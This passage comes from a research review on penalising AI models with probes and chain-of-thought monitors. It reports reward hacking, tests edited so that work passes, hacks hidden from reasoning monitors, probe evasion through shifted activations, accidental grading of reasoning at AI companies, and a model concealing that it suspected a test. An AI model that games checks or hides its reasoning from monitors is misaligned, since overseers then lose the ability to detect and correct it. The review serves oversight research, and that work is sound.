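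The probe also did not specify what a good answer looks like. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". A large share of the responses were broken text, particularly on Mistral. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training, however.

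### Penalising use instead of presence

Fel and colleagues also tried a penalty that is closer to an explanation objective than an ordinary probe score. It measures how much the model's output would change if the activations moved along a concept's direction v:

penalty = average of (∇s(h) · v)²

where s(h) is the output computed from the activations h. A model may then represent the concept as long as its output doesn't depend on it. This is still only one direction at one layer, but it concerns what the model does with the information.

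In one test, DINOv2, an image model, had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in the training photographs was over water and every landbird was over land, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, it classified 51.6% of images correctly for the hardest combination of bird and background. With a penalty on the background direction, that accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the variant of the method.

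Those results depended on refreshing v. When the researchers held it fixed, the network moved the background information to a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Fel and colleagues worked out how fast this happens in a two-layer linear network. Suppose a fixed projection P removes the old direction of an unwanted feature, and w is the output layer's weights. Just after the removal, the feature's influence on the output starts to return at a rate that depends on

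‖Pw‖ × β

where ‖Pw‖ is the strength with which the output layer reads the remaining directions, and β is the weight that the best linear predictor would give the feature. A feature that is more useful for the task therefore comes back faster. Each refresh removes it again, which raises the task loss and starts the next round of regrowth. For DINOv2, refreshing every 50 steps was fast enough to keep up, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from about 85% to 95%.

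The exact form of the penalty also affected what a monitor could still detect. Under the formula above, the trained network kept representing the background but stopped relying on it. A variant that multiplies the gradient by the activation along v can also reach zero if the activation disappears. With that variant, the network's representations of land and water scenes merged, and a monitor could no longer read the background from them.

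The multiplied version worked best on a language model. Preference training makes OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, in that it changes its answer more often when a user objects. Fewer than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic, so filtering the data hardly helps. The penalty kept sycophancy at its level before preference training, while the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from that training. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still scored perfectly.

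### Gradient or reward

Keeping the gradient out of the probe protects the original probe much better, at least when the unwanted behaviour disappears quickly. Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches in a game where Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target, and the exact value was in a file that the model was told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

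The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward in three separate setups, with gradients passing through the score, without gradients, and with the score computed by a separate frozen model. All three nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions reached 96–98%. They differed in their effect on the original probe. The table also includes the harmful-answer experiments with Mistral and Llama.

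| Task and measure | Route of the score into training | Original probe before | Original probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy after 150 updates | Gradient | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy after 150 updates | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC after 50 updates | Gradient | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC after 50 updates | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |

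In the harmful-answer experiments, training with a gradient through the probe made the original probe less accurate, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used in training. Refitting improved the model's behaviour but didn't prevent this loss of accuracy. In both cases, a new linear probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy. To check that the gradient was responsible, the researchers added a gradient through the probe to a method that had worked only through the model's text. The original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These results come from one training run per setting.

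*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* compared similar methods on a much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. One method added a frozen probe's score to the loss as a penalty while the model trained on toxic comments. This training raised the share of toxic responses from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it. The penalty also lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942. In the other method, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe picked the best and worst as a preference pair. Training on these pairs lowered toxicity from 0.23 to 0.14, and the probe's AUROC afterwards was 0.977. When a text classifier picked the pairs instead, toxicity fell to 0.11.

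The pattern matches the one in the larger models, but the evidence is weak. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 prompts and a single run, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three responses. When the researchers varied the penalty's weight by a factor of 1,000, toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 with no clear trend.

However, using a probe only in the reward is not always safe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tests its code. They penalised the model whenever a probe flagged this, with no gradient through the probe, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

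The trained models evaded the probe through changes in their text or in their activations, and the researchers tested for each. They fed the trained model's answers to the original model and applied the probe there. If the probe missed the hack, the text had changed. They also compared the probe's scores for the same text in the two models, and a lower score in the trained one meant that its activations had shifted. In every run with a probe penalty, the text changed first. The activations shifted later, after hacking had become the main strategy.

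One likely reason this happened here and hardly at all in the number game is that the number game's penalty ended the cheating within ten updates. Once a model stops cheating, the reward can no longer favour cheating attempts with low probe scores. In the programming task the hacking continued, so training could keep favouring the hacks that the probe scored lowest. If so, failing to suppress the behaviour early is more dangerous than it looks, because it gives training time to damage the monitor too.

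### Reading the score from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's arrangement, in which a frozen copy of the model computes the score, to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the model's writing, and the model then had to keep, retract or correct each one. A second set of probes, trained to imitate a larger model with web search, read the frozen copy's activations and graded the model's response. The researchers multiplied the probes' score by grades for legibility and relevance, which made it harder to earn reward with strange text.

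Hallucinations fell by 58% overall, but the change in the trained model itself accounts for only 10 percentage points of that. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections fixing false claims. The untrained model's hallucinations fell by about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

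The trained model showed no sign of evasion. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't learned to say less. The grading probes also selected equally good corrections when run on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues checked this on only one seed. They think the desired behaviour was easier to learn than evasion in this case, but say more optimisation could change that.

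In the harmful-answer experiments of Fel and colleagues, a reward from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on both models, far below the level the gradient method reached. But the models also refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% under the gradient method. With longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

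### Errors that training can exploit

A detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty. Cundy and Gleave found that the outcome of training can depend sharply on the detector. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie. They fitted a lie detector to 5% of the data and used it only to help label the rest.

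When the model learned from its own attempts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it ended up lying either rarely or nearly always, depending on the detector. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 93% when the detector caught only 57%. The switch happened at a detection rate of roughly 70–75%. When the model instead learned from ready-made pairs of answers with DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and rose smoothly as detection got worse.

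The honest results may be partly due to a crude reward model, a second network that GRPO needs and that learns to predict the labels. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the reward model apparently had too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. A reward model with access to the true rewards generally produced more deception at the same detection rate. A larger reward model might also learn the pattern from fewer examples, although the three sizes of Llama that Cundy and Gleave tried, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend.

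The detector's scores still distinguished many lies from truthful answers, even when those lies evaded detection. In the run where 93% of answers were lies, almost every answer scored just below the alarm threshold, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

Wong and colleagues used an artificial monitor to separate accuracy from exploitability. The monitor had labels showing which answers were hacks but gave the wrong verdict at random on a fixed share of them, so the model had no pattern to learn. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges that started out at least as accurate.

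A hack earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and takes away 3 points each time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, with a 10% chance of a false alarm, earns more on average, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. But with a real monitor, the model can find a type of hack that always gets through, which earns the full 3.5.

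An argument-finder's errors are systematic too, so training against an explanation penalty could exploit them in the same way.

Training a probe on examples of the exact hack helped, but developers could not easily use this approach. Wong and colleagues fitted such a probe to answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, they saw no hacking and no shift in the activations. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking but deteriorated as a monitor. Its score for the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as much as the ordinary probe's score did.

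Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented any shift in the activations, though some runs still learned hacks that the probe didn't detect. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but shifted the activations more. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs degenerated: the model stopped producing correct answers and earned its reward from the probe. In the number game, discarding the answers that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

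More elaborate probes are not an obvious solution. Wong and colleagues used a probe with an attention mechanism and a nonlinear layer, and Qwen3-4B still evaded it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* got better results from a set of 16 nonlinear probes than from one linear probe, though both started out about equally accurate. Both failed when frozen. In the toxicity experiments, ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did.

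A different monitor may not provide an independent check either. When Qwen3-4B was trained against a language-model judge that read its code, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

### Whether the model has another way to succeed

Honest success in the number game was easier than it looked because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. A model could get full reward without opening the file, so a penalty on cheating only had to push it towards an honest solution that earned the same reward.

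The programming problems were harder, and the original model solved only about 20% of them. Without a monitor, all runs on these problems ended in reward hacking. With easier problems mixed in, the model initially solved 49%, only 60% of runs ended in reward hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Monitored runs also hacked less on the easier problems. Easier problems let the model earn rewards for honest solutions early, before it finds the loophole.

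At the opposite extreme, the twelve-block toy network described earlier had a task with no honest alternative. It had to compute 32 outputs, each depending on its own input feature and on one shared number, which represents something like an intention to deceive. The probe at layer 2 penalised this number. The first two blocks had only 32 units between them, too few to finish the calculation, so the network had to carry the shared number past layer 2 in some form to do the task well.

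The probe was refitted every two steps so that the network could not evade it simply by shifting or rotating its activations. The network still learned the task, with a final error of about 0.007, whereas a network that dropped the shared number after two blocks could have done no better than about 0.02. A newly fitted linear probe at layer 2 had an AUROC of only 0.62. In later layers, new probes were almost perfect again, and changing the activations along the probe's direction from layer 4 onwards changed the output as expected, so the network was still using the number.

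This is the clearest evidence that refreshing a linear probe doesn't always prevent obfuscation, but it is also the most artificial case, because the network couldn't succeed without the feature that the probe penalised. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can find a hidden encoding, but not that it would do so if the network could solve the task without hiding anything. The penalty also covered only one layer. When the designer penalised several, the network had more difficulty hiding the number while still doing the task. Other researchers have deliberately trained language models to evade detectors and succeeded, which also shows that evasion is possible but not that ordinary training tends to produce it.

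### Broken probes and missing information

The toy network differs from the language models in what a new probe could find. Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each of which allows more of the original probe to change:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a new nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Fit a probe at a different layer.
5. Give the input or output to a different model.

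In the language-model experiments that refitted a probe, training usually damaged level 1 and left level 2 mostly intact. After 400 updates with gradients passed through the probe, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, so the information was still there in a form that a linear probe could read.

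In the toy network, level 2 failed as well, but level 4 worked. Fel and colleagues saw the same thing in DINOv2 when they used LEACE, a method that removes a concept from a layer so that linear probes can't find it. They applied LEACE at layer 9 and kept training the network. A new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later. A real network can therefore carry information past a linear monitor and use it in later layers, at least in a vision task where the information is useful.

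Success at level 3 is not conclusive because, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, a nonlinear probe may memorise its training examples instead of finding something that the model represents. In both networks, the recovery in later layers is stronger evidence because it used only linear probes.

If probes fail at every level within the model, the information may be gone, which could be what the developers wanted. Some of the penalties on DINOv2's final layer made the model stop representing the background, and no later layer could have recovered it.

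A probe can also get worse when nobody trains against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models with rewards for verifiable answers and used a probe to measure whether the model could tell if a problem's answer was derivable. In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the original probe's average score for underivable problems had drifted above zero, to between +2 and +13. Any score above zero means "derivable", so the probe typically misclassified these problems. It still separated them from derivable problems, which scored between +22 and +27, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99.

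In the toxicity experiments, new probes had an AUROC of only 0.770 on the model trained on pairs chosen by the text classifier, which did not use activations, compared with 0.926 on the model trained on pairs chosen by a single probe. This is one noisy run, and a model that rarely produces toxic text leaves few examples to test a probe on. Still, it means that a drop in a probe's accuracy is not enough to prove obfuscation. Researchers need to compare it with the drop after similar training without the probe.

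The good results at level 2 are also limited, because Fel and colleagues tested their probes on text that the trained model hadn't written, such as a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers. A high AUROC on this text means that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading it. It doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognise the model's remaining misbehaviour, which training may have selected for being hard to detect.

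Refitting a probe, which worked well in these experiments, also needs labelled examples of the behaviour. Researchers could label toxic comments, forbidden files and overwritten tests without looking inside the model. There may be no labelled examples of a model successfully deceiving its developers, or of a catastrophe that has never happened.

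## What happened when models were graded on their written reasoning?

Monitoring written reasoning often requires no labelled examples, unlike fitting a probe, because a model may write in plain English what it is about to do. Researchers ask another language model to check the text for signs of cheating. Developers can use its answer as a score for bad behaviour and include that score in the reward, as they could with a probe or an explanation objective. OpenAI has done this as an experiment, and several companies have accidentally let their graders see the reasoning of their most capable models.

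Written reasoning differs from an argument π mainly in that the model produces it itself, whereas an argument-finder would produce π by reading the model's weights. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text influences the answer, but much of the computation happens in the activations and never appears in the text. Training can therefore lower a penalty on the text by changing what the model writes without changing the mechanism behind the bad behaviour.

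### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI published the first clear demonstration in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first tested how much a monitor could learn from a frontier model's reasoning during training. The model had to add features to software until all the tests passed. It found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model, monitored the attempts using a simple prompt.

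| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both types combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and written reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning helped so much because the model openly wrote out its plans. In one example, it wrote that the tests only checked a certain function and that a real solution would be hard, then considered making the function always return "true".

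To test the effect of training against such a monitor, Baker and colleagues gave a less capable model small codebases in which some tests were failing, and rewarded it for making every test pass. They instructed it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but deliberately left the tests editable. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests once those were restored. This check missed some other kinds of cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answers, but it didn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

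Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on. GPT-4o, which monitored only the model's reasoning in this experiment, caught almost all of the cheating from about halfway through training. The researchers then trained another copy that earned the reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o didn't flag its reasoning. This copy cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate", and the share of its cheating that GPT-4o caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the model discussed a few possible fixes and which functions to check, then edited a test so that it would pass.

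The penalty reduced the total amount of cheating but increased the amount that went undetected. In a made-up example, the unpenalised model cheats on 80 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 78. The penalised model cheats on 40 and the monitor catches 1. Cheating has halved, but undetected cheating has risen from 2 tasks to 39. The developers would see flagged tasks fall from 78 to 1.

Training could settle on hidden cheating because a hidden cheat earned the same full reward as an honest solution, and editing a test is usually easier than repairing the code. Open cheating earned nothing under the penalty. In the three-flag model, the hidden mechanism earned only half as much task reward as the visible one, but here the model lost no reward by leaving its plan out of the text. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the same incentive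 for any imperfect monitor that penalises the violations it detects.

Baker and colleagues also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter. For each task, they sampled up to 32 solutions and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model and cheated no more often, even with the filter applied to both. About a quarter of the way through training, accepted solutions from the penalised model began to contain much more cheating, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low.

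By the middle of training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. That is inconvenient, but developers can see from it that something is wrong. They would not get this warning from the penalised model, which could always produce an acceptable solution. Developers could in principle stop training before the monitor fails, but they would need a separate measure of cheating to know when. Baker and colleagues had one only because they designed the tasks around a kind of cheating they could detect automatically.

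Hiding was unusually easy in this experiment. The monitor didn't read the model's actions, which would have revealed the edits to the tests, and the model hardly needs a written plan to change one line of a test. More complex cheating may require the model to work through the steps in writing, where a monitor could detect it. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing it down. The monitor also stayed fixed throughout, like the frozen probes that models evaded in other experiments, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor would work if developers kept retraining it.

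### Google's accidental penalty

Google came across a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which explains that this was a small run and not part of any production model. The report gives three measurements, each taken at the start and end of training:

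- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure is a 61% fall in how often certain words appeared. People often summarise it as a fall in the number of hacks the model mentioned, but the other two figures suggest that this number fell much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 89 mentioned and 11 unmentioned. If hacks became 26% more common, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only 10%, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled. For the first figure to fit, the model must also have used fewer hacking-related words when it did mention a hack. This calculation is rough because the solution features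 are only an indirect sign of how many hacks there were.

Google also had a comparison run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in disclosure, although it is only one pair of runs. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking features, because models often learn more hacks during training anyway, as OpenAI's unpenalised model did.

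OpenAI's model cheated less than it would have without a penalty, but hacking in Google's run appears to have increased despite the penalty. Google's model still mentioned most of its hacks, so a monitor would have remained useful. But a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen hacking-related language fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

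Models may also differ in how easily they can keep things out of their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released before the benchmark existed, scores highest. If this ability makes hiding easier to learn, the same pressure could do more damage to one company's models than to another's.

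### Accidents in production models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both discovered that graders could see the reasoning of models they later released. A grader that sees the reasoning may ignore it, or reward it for being clear or confident. But if the grader gives a lower score when the model mentions something bad, training will teach the model not to mention it, even if no one intended the penalty.

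Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed the largest known exposure, in Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the incident in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). It later reviewed OpenAI's incident in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

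| Models | Share of training episodes exposed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Graphical computer use, office tasks and some science and technical problems |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a separate earlier error | Under 0.01% | Mostly near the end of training |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | At most 1.5% | Language-model graders could read the reasoning |

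Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, to grading. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, since Anthropic apparently hadn't decided whether to avoid training on reasoning.

Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's procedures. Checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also suggests a test that developers could automate, which changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

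The exposure had limited consequences for Anthropic's safety case because, as Redwood Research notes, the company's risk report didn't rely much on being able to monitor the model's reasoning. Redwood still considers the error harmful because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what the model intends. Future models could inherit the problem if Anthropic trains them on reasoning from the affected models.

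In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect reasoning in grader inputs, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made a similar mistake.

OpenAI concluded, for several reasons, that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Giving the graders access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well the models' reasoning can be monitored, stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. For another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training without the error and got about the same score. It also deliberately trained models on their reasoning to see how quickly various properties of the text changed. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more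 samples than any released model had received, and the pressure wasn't enough to change those properties.

### What an average score can miss

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that a small change in what the model discloses could matter a lot without affecting the average score.

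In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the exposed trajectories, and the grader gives a lower reward in exactly those cases. Over time, the model learns not to mention the goal, but the rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so the monitorability score stays the same. Those trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of training, or 15 in a million (Redwood's post has a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

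An average is a poor way to detect this kind of loss, even if it includes the relevant cases. Suppose the goal is relevant in ten of a test's 10,000 examples, and the model originally disclosed it in all ten. If training removes all ten disclosures, the test's overall score can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the test had no such examples, its score wouldn't change at all.

OpenAI's comparison of graders has a similar limit. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. But two blind graders might easily disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

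Whether an influence that weak matters depends on how long training lasts. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text). If 1.5% of the run was exposed and the reasoning affected 1% of those scores, about 1.5 billion tokens were under pressure. That is plausibly more than in almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI's own experiments reduce this concern for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare habit of mentioning misaligned goals might respond to training at a very different speed.

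Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress concerning statements. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Developers would mainly lose evidence that the model had bad goals, so they might release it, or train the next model on its outputs, when they would otherwise have investigated.

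### What the companies do now

Google has the clearest policy, which is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa present the accidental penalty as an example of why Google has this policy.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on reasoning and accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model. OpenAI now has an automatic detection system to enforce this. Baker and colleagues also addressed one of the main commercial reasons for training on reasoning, which is that users may see it. Raw reasoning can contain dangerous information even when the model then refuses the request. Developers could have a separate model write a summary for users, so that the original reasoning would not have to follow content rules.

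Anthropic treats the recent exposures as technical errors, so it evidently doesn't intend its graders to read the reasoning. But Redwood believed in 2026 that Anthropic had not made preserving monitorability a top priority, unlike the parts of its safety plan that it relied on more.

These policies cover only direct grading. Redwood thinks that training on final answers, which can also change how a model reasons, may do more damage than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A model may also write down less of its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe this has happened with OpenAI's Astra. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and others had asked developers to report such changes.

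### From written reasoning to arguments about weights

The experiments with written reasoning probably make an argument-finder look easier to evade than it is. A model can evade a monitor that reads only its reasoning by leaving something out. But if an argument covers the mechanism behind a bad behaviour, training has to change that mechanism to change the estimate, rather than just what the model writes about the behaviour. The probe experiments show that a small change can be enough when the explanation covers only one direction in one layer, but a more complete argument should be harder to evade.

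Written reasoning can also lack the relevant information. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways for a monitor to fail. Either the text doesn't contain enough information to predict the behaviour, or it does but the monitor can't interpret it, as when the reasoning is in French and the monitor can read only English. A better monitor can fix only the second problem. The weights always contain the whole mechanism, so an argument-finder can fail only in the second way, but it would still fail if finding the mechanism took more compute than anyone has.

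Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos Preview's internals. The tools revealed that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning.

In other respects, an argument-finder would be in a weaker position than someone who reads the reasoning. Models learn from human text, so their reasoning starts out in a language that people and other models understand. On hard problems, they may also need to write out intermediate steps to get the right answer, and a penalty that made those steps useless would lower the task reward. Nothing comparable keeps a mechanism easy for an argument-finder to describe, because the model never uses π to do its task, and a less accurate π wouldn't lower the task reward.

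An explanation penalty could also act faster than the penalty in OpenAI's experiment, which affected the model only through the reward. This is because gradient descent could optimize an explanation penalty directly if the estimator used to compute it is differentiable.

Training against a heuristic estimator would raise almost the same measurement problem. OpenAI could restore the original tests and see that its penalised model was still cheating, and Google could look for signs of hacking in the solutions. Without these checks, both companies would have seen only a reassuring drop in the cheating their monitors detected. Developers would have no such check on a heuristic estimator for catastrophes too rare to appear in any sample. If the estimated rate fell from one in a million to one in a trillion after training with a penalty, they would have no simple way to tell whether the model had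 become safer.

Redwood's test for accidental exposure could be adapted for arguments. Developers who want to keep an explanation detached could replace π with a different argument and check that the next update to the model's weights is identical. If the update changes, the explanation objective is affecting training. The test wouldn't catch indirect effects, such as developers reading the explanation and then changing the training tasks. OpenAI's researchers introduced this kind of indirect effect when they fixed bugs that their monitor had helped them find. They warned that this could gradually favour hacks that the monitor misses, although they had seen no evidence of it.

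## Does a detached explanation escape the pressure?

A stop-gradient keeps an explanation's score out of the weight updates, but developers who compute the score will presumably act on it. If they discard a model because its explanation predicts bad behaviour, the score has influenced which model they end up with. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used a thought experiment to argue that this influence is not simply a weaker form of the pressure from an explanation penalty.

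### Throwing models away

Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that tries to do what they want), and one idea in ten works. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to defeat, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails can produce a misaligned model that passes.

If the developers add a penalty to the loss for failing the test, MacDermott expects the final model to pass, but with about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if there were no test. Gradient descent would make the small change needed to pass. This is a judgement about how training would go, since nobody can derive the path that gradient descent takes.

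Alternatively, the developers can run the test only after training. They train a model with a random idea from the list, keep the model if it passes, and otherwise discard it and try another idea. Out of 100 runs, they should expect the following.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Finding it takes an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, runs. The 50% figure follows from the set-up by Bayes' rule, unlike the 10% figure.

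More generally, let g be the share of runs that are good and pass, and h the share that are bad and pass. Then

P(good | pass) = g/(g + h)

Filtering removes the runs that fail, most of which are visibly bad, and leaves g and h unchanged. A penalty can change both. In the worst case, it turns all 81 visible failures into hidden ones, so that g is 0.10, h is 0.90, and only 10% of models that pass are aligned. A penalty that repaired some failures would raise g as well.

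MacDermott accepts that the real numbers could be much worse. If only 1% of runs give an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Better tests would help. With the same 1% base rate, passing one test of the original quality raises that chance to 8%, and passing two independent ones raises it to 45%. But the developers would need about 56 runs to find a model that passes both. The two tests also have to fail on different models, so a second argument-finder with the same blind spots as the first would add nothing.

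A reader also pointed out that the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until something passes will then get an aligned model 10% of the time, exactly as if they had no test, because a misaligned model will eventually pass too. But the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many attempts it took. It is 50% for a pass on the first attempt, 10% on the second and about 1% on the third. A pass after a string of failures is therefore much weaker evidence than the formula for independent runs suggests.

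### How a detached score reaches the weights

Developers save many checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training) and may release the one with the best score. Suppose ten checkpoints differ in how badly they behave, and the estimator's errors are as large as those differences. If both follow bell curves, the checkpoint with the best score will appear about 2.2 standard deviations better than average but will actually be about 1.1 better. Choosing it still helps, but half of the apparent improvement is estimator error.

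Developers may also use the score to decide what the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, they can discard any output that the monitor flags, so that only the remaining outputs update the weights. The explanation is then no longer fully detached, even though the score is not part of the reward, because training can reinforce bad behaviour only when the monitor misses it.

*Steering RL Training* calls this method screening. Screening gives the model no reason to disguise a particular hack, but it does nothing to discourage the hacks that get through. This fits what Wong and colleagues found when they discarded flagged answers. The activations did not shift, but some hacks went undetected.

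Retraining on flagged cases has a similar effect. If developers fine-tune the model on a corrected answer for each flagged case, and this fixes all of those cases but no others, only the cases the explanation missed remain. As with a penalty that removes everything in π, the model is better, but the explanation now gives the same reading as it would for a perfect model.

The least visible way for the pressure to reach the model is through the researchers. They see a warning, change the data or the learning rate, and train again until the warning goes away. The score is never part of a gradient or reward, but every change depends on it. The standard precaution in machine learning is to keep some measurements out of this loop. Anthropic did this in work on alignment failures, such as deception and power seeking, in small open models. For each failure, the researchers used some benchmarks to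 improve the method, held out others, and used a third set to check that the model stayed capable. Developers could hold out an argument-finder in the same way if they had two that were different enough.

### When repeated selection becomes training

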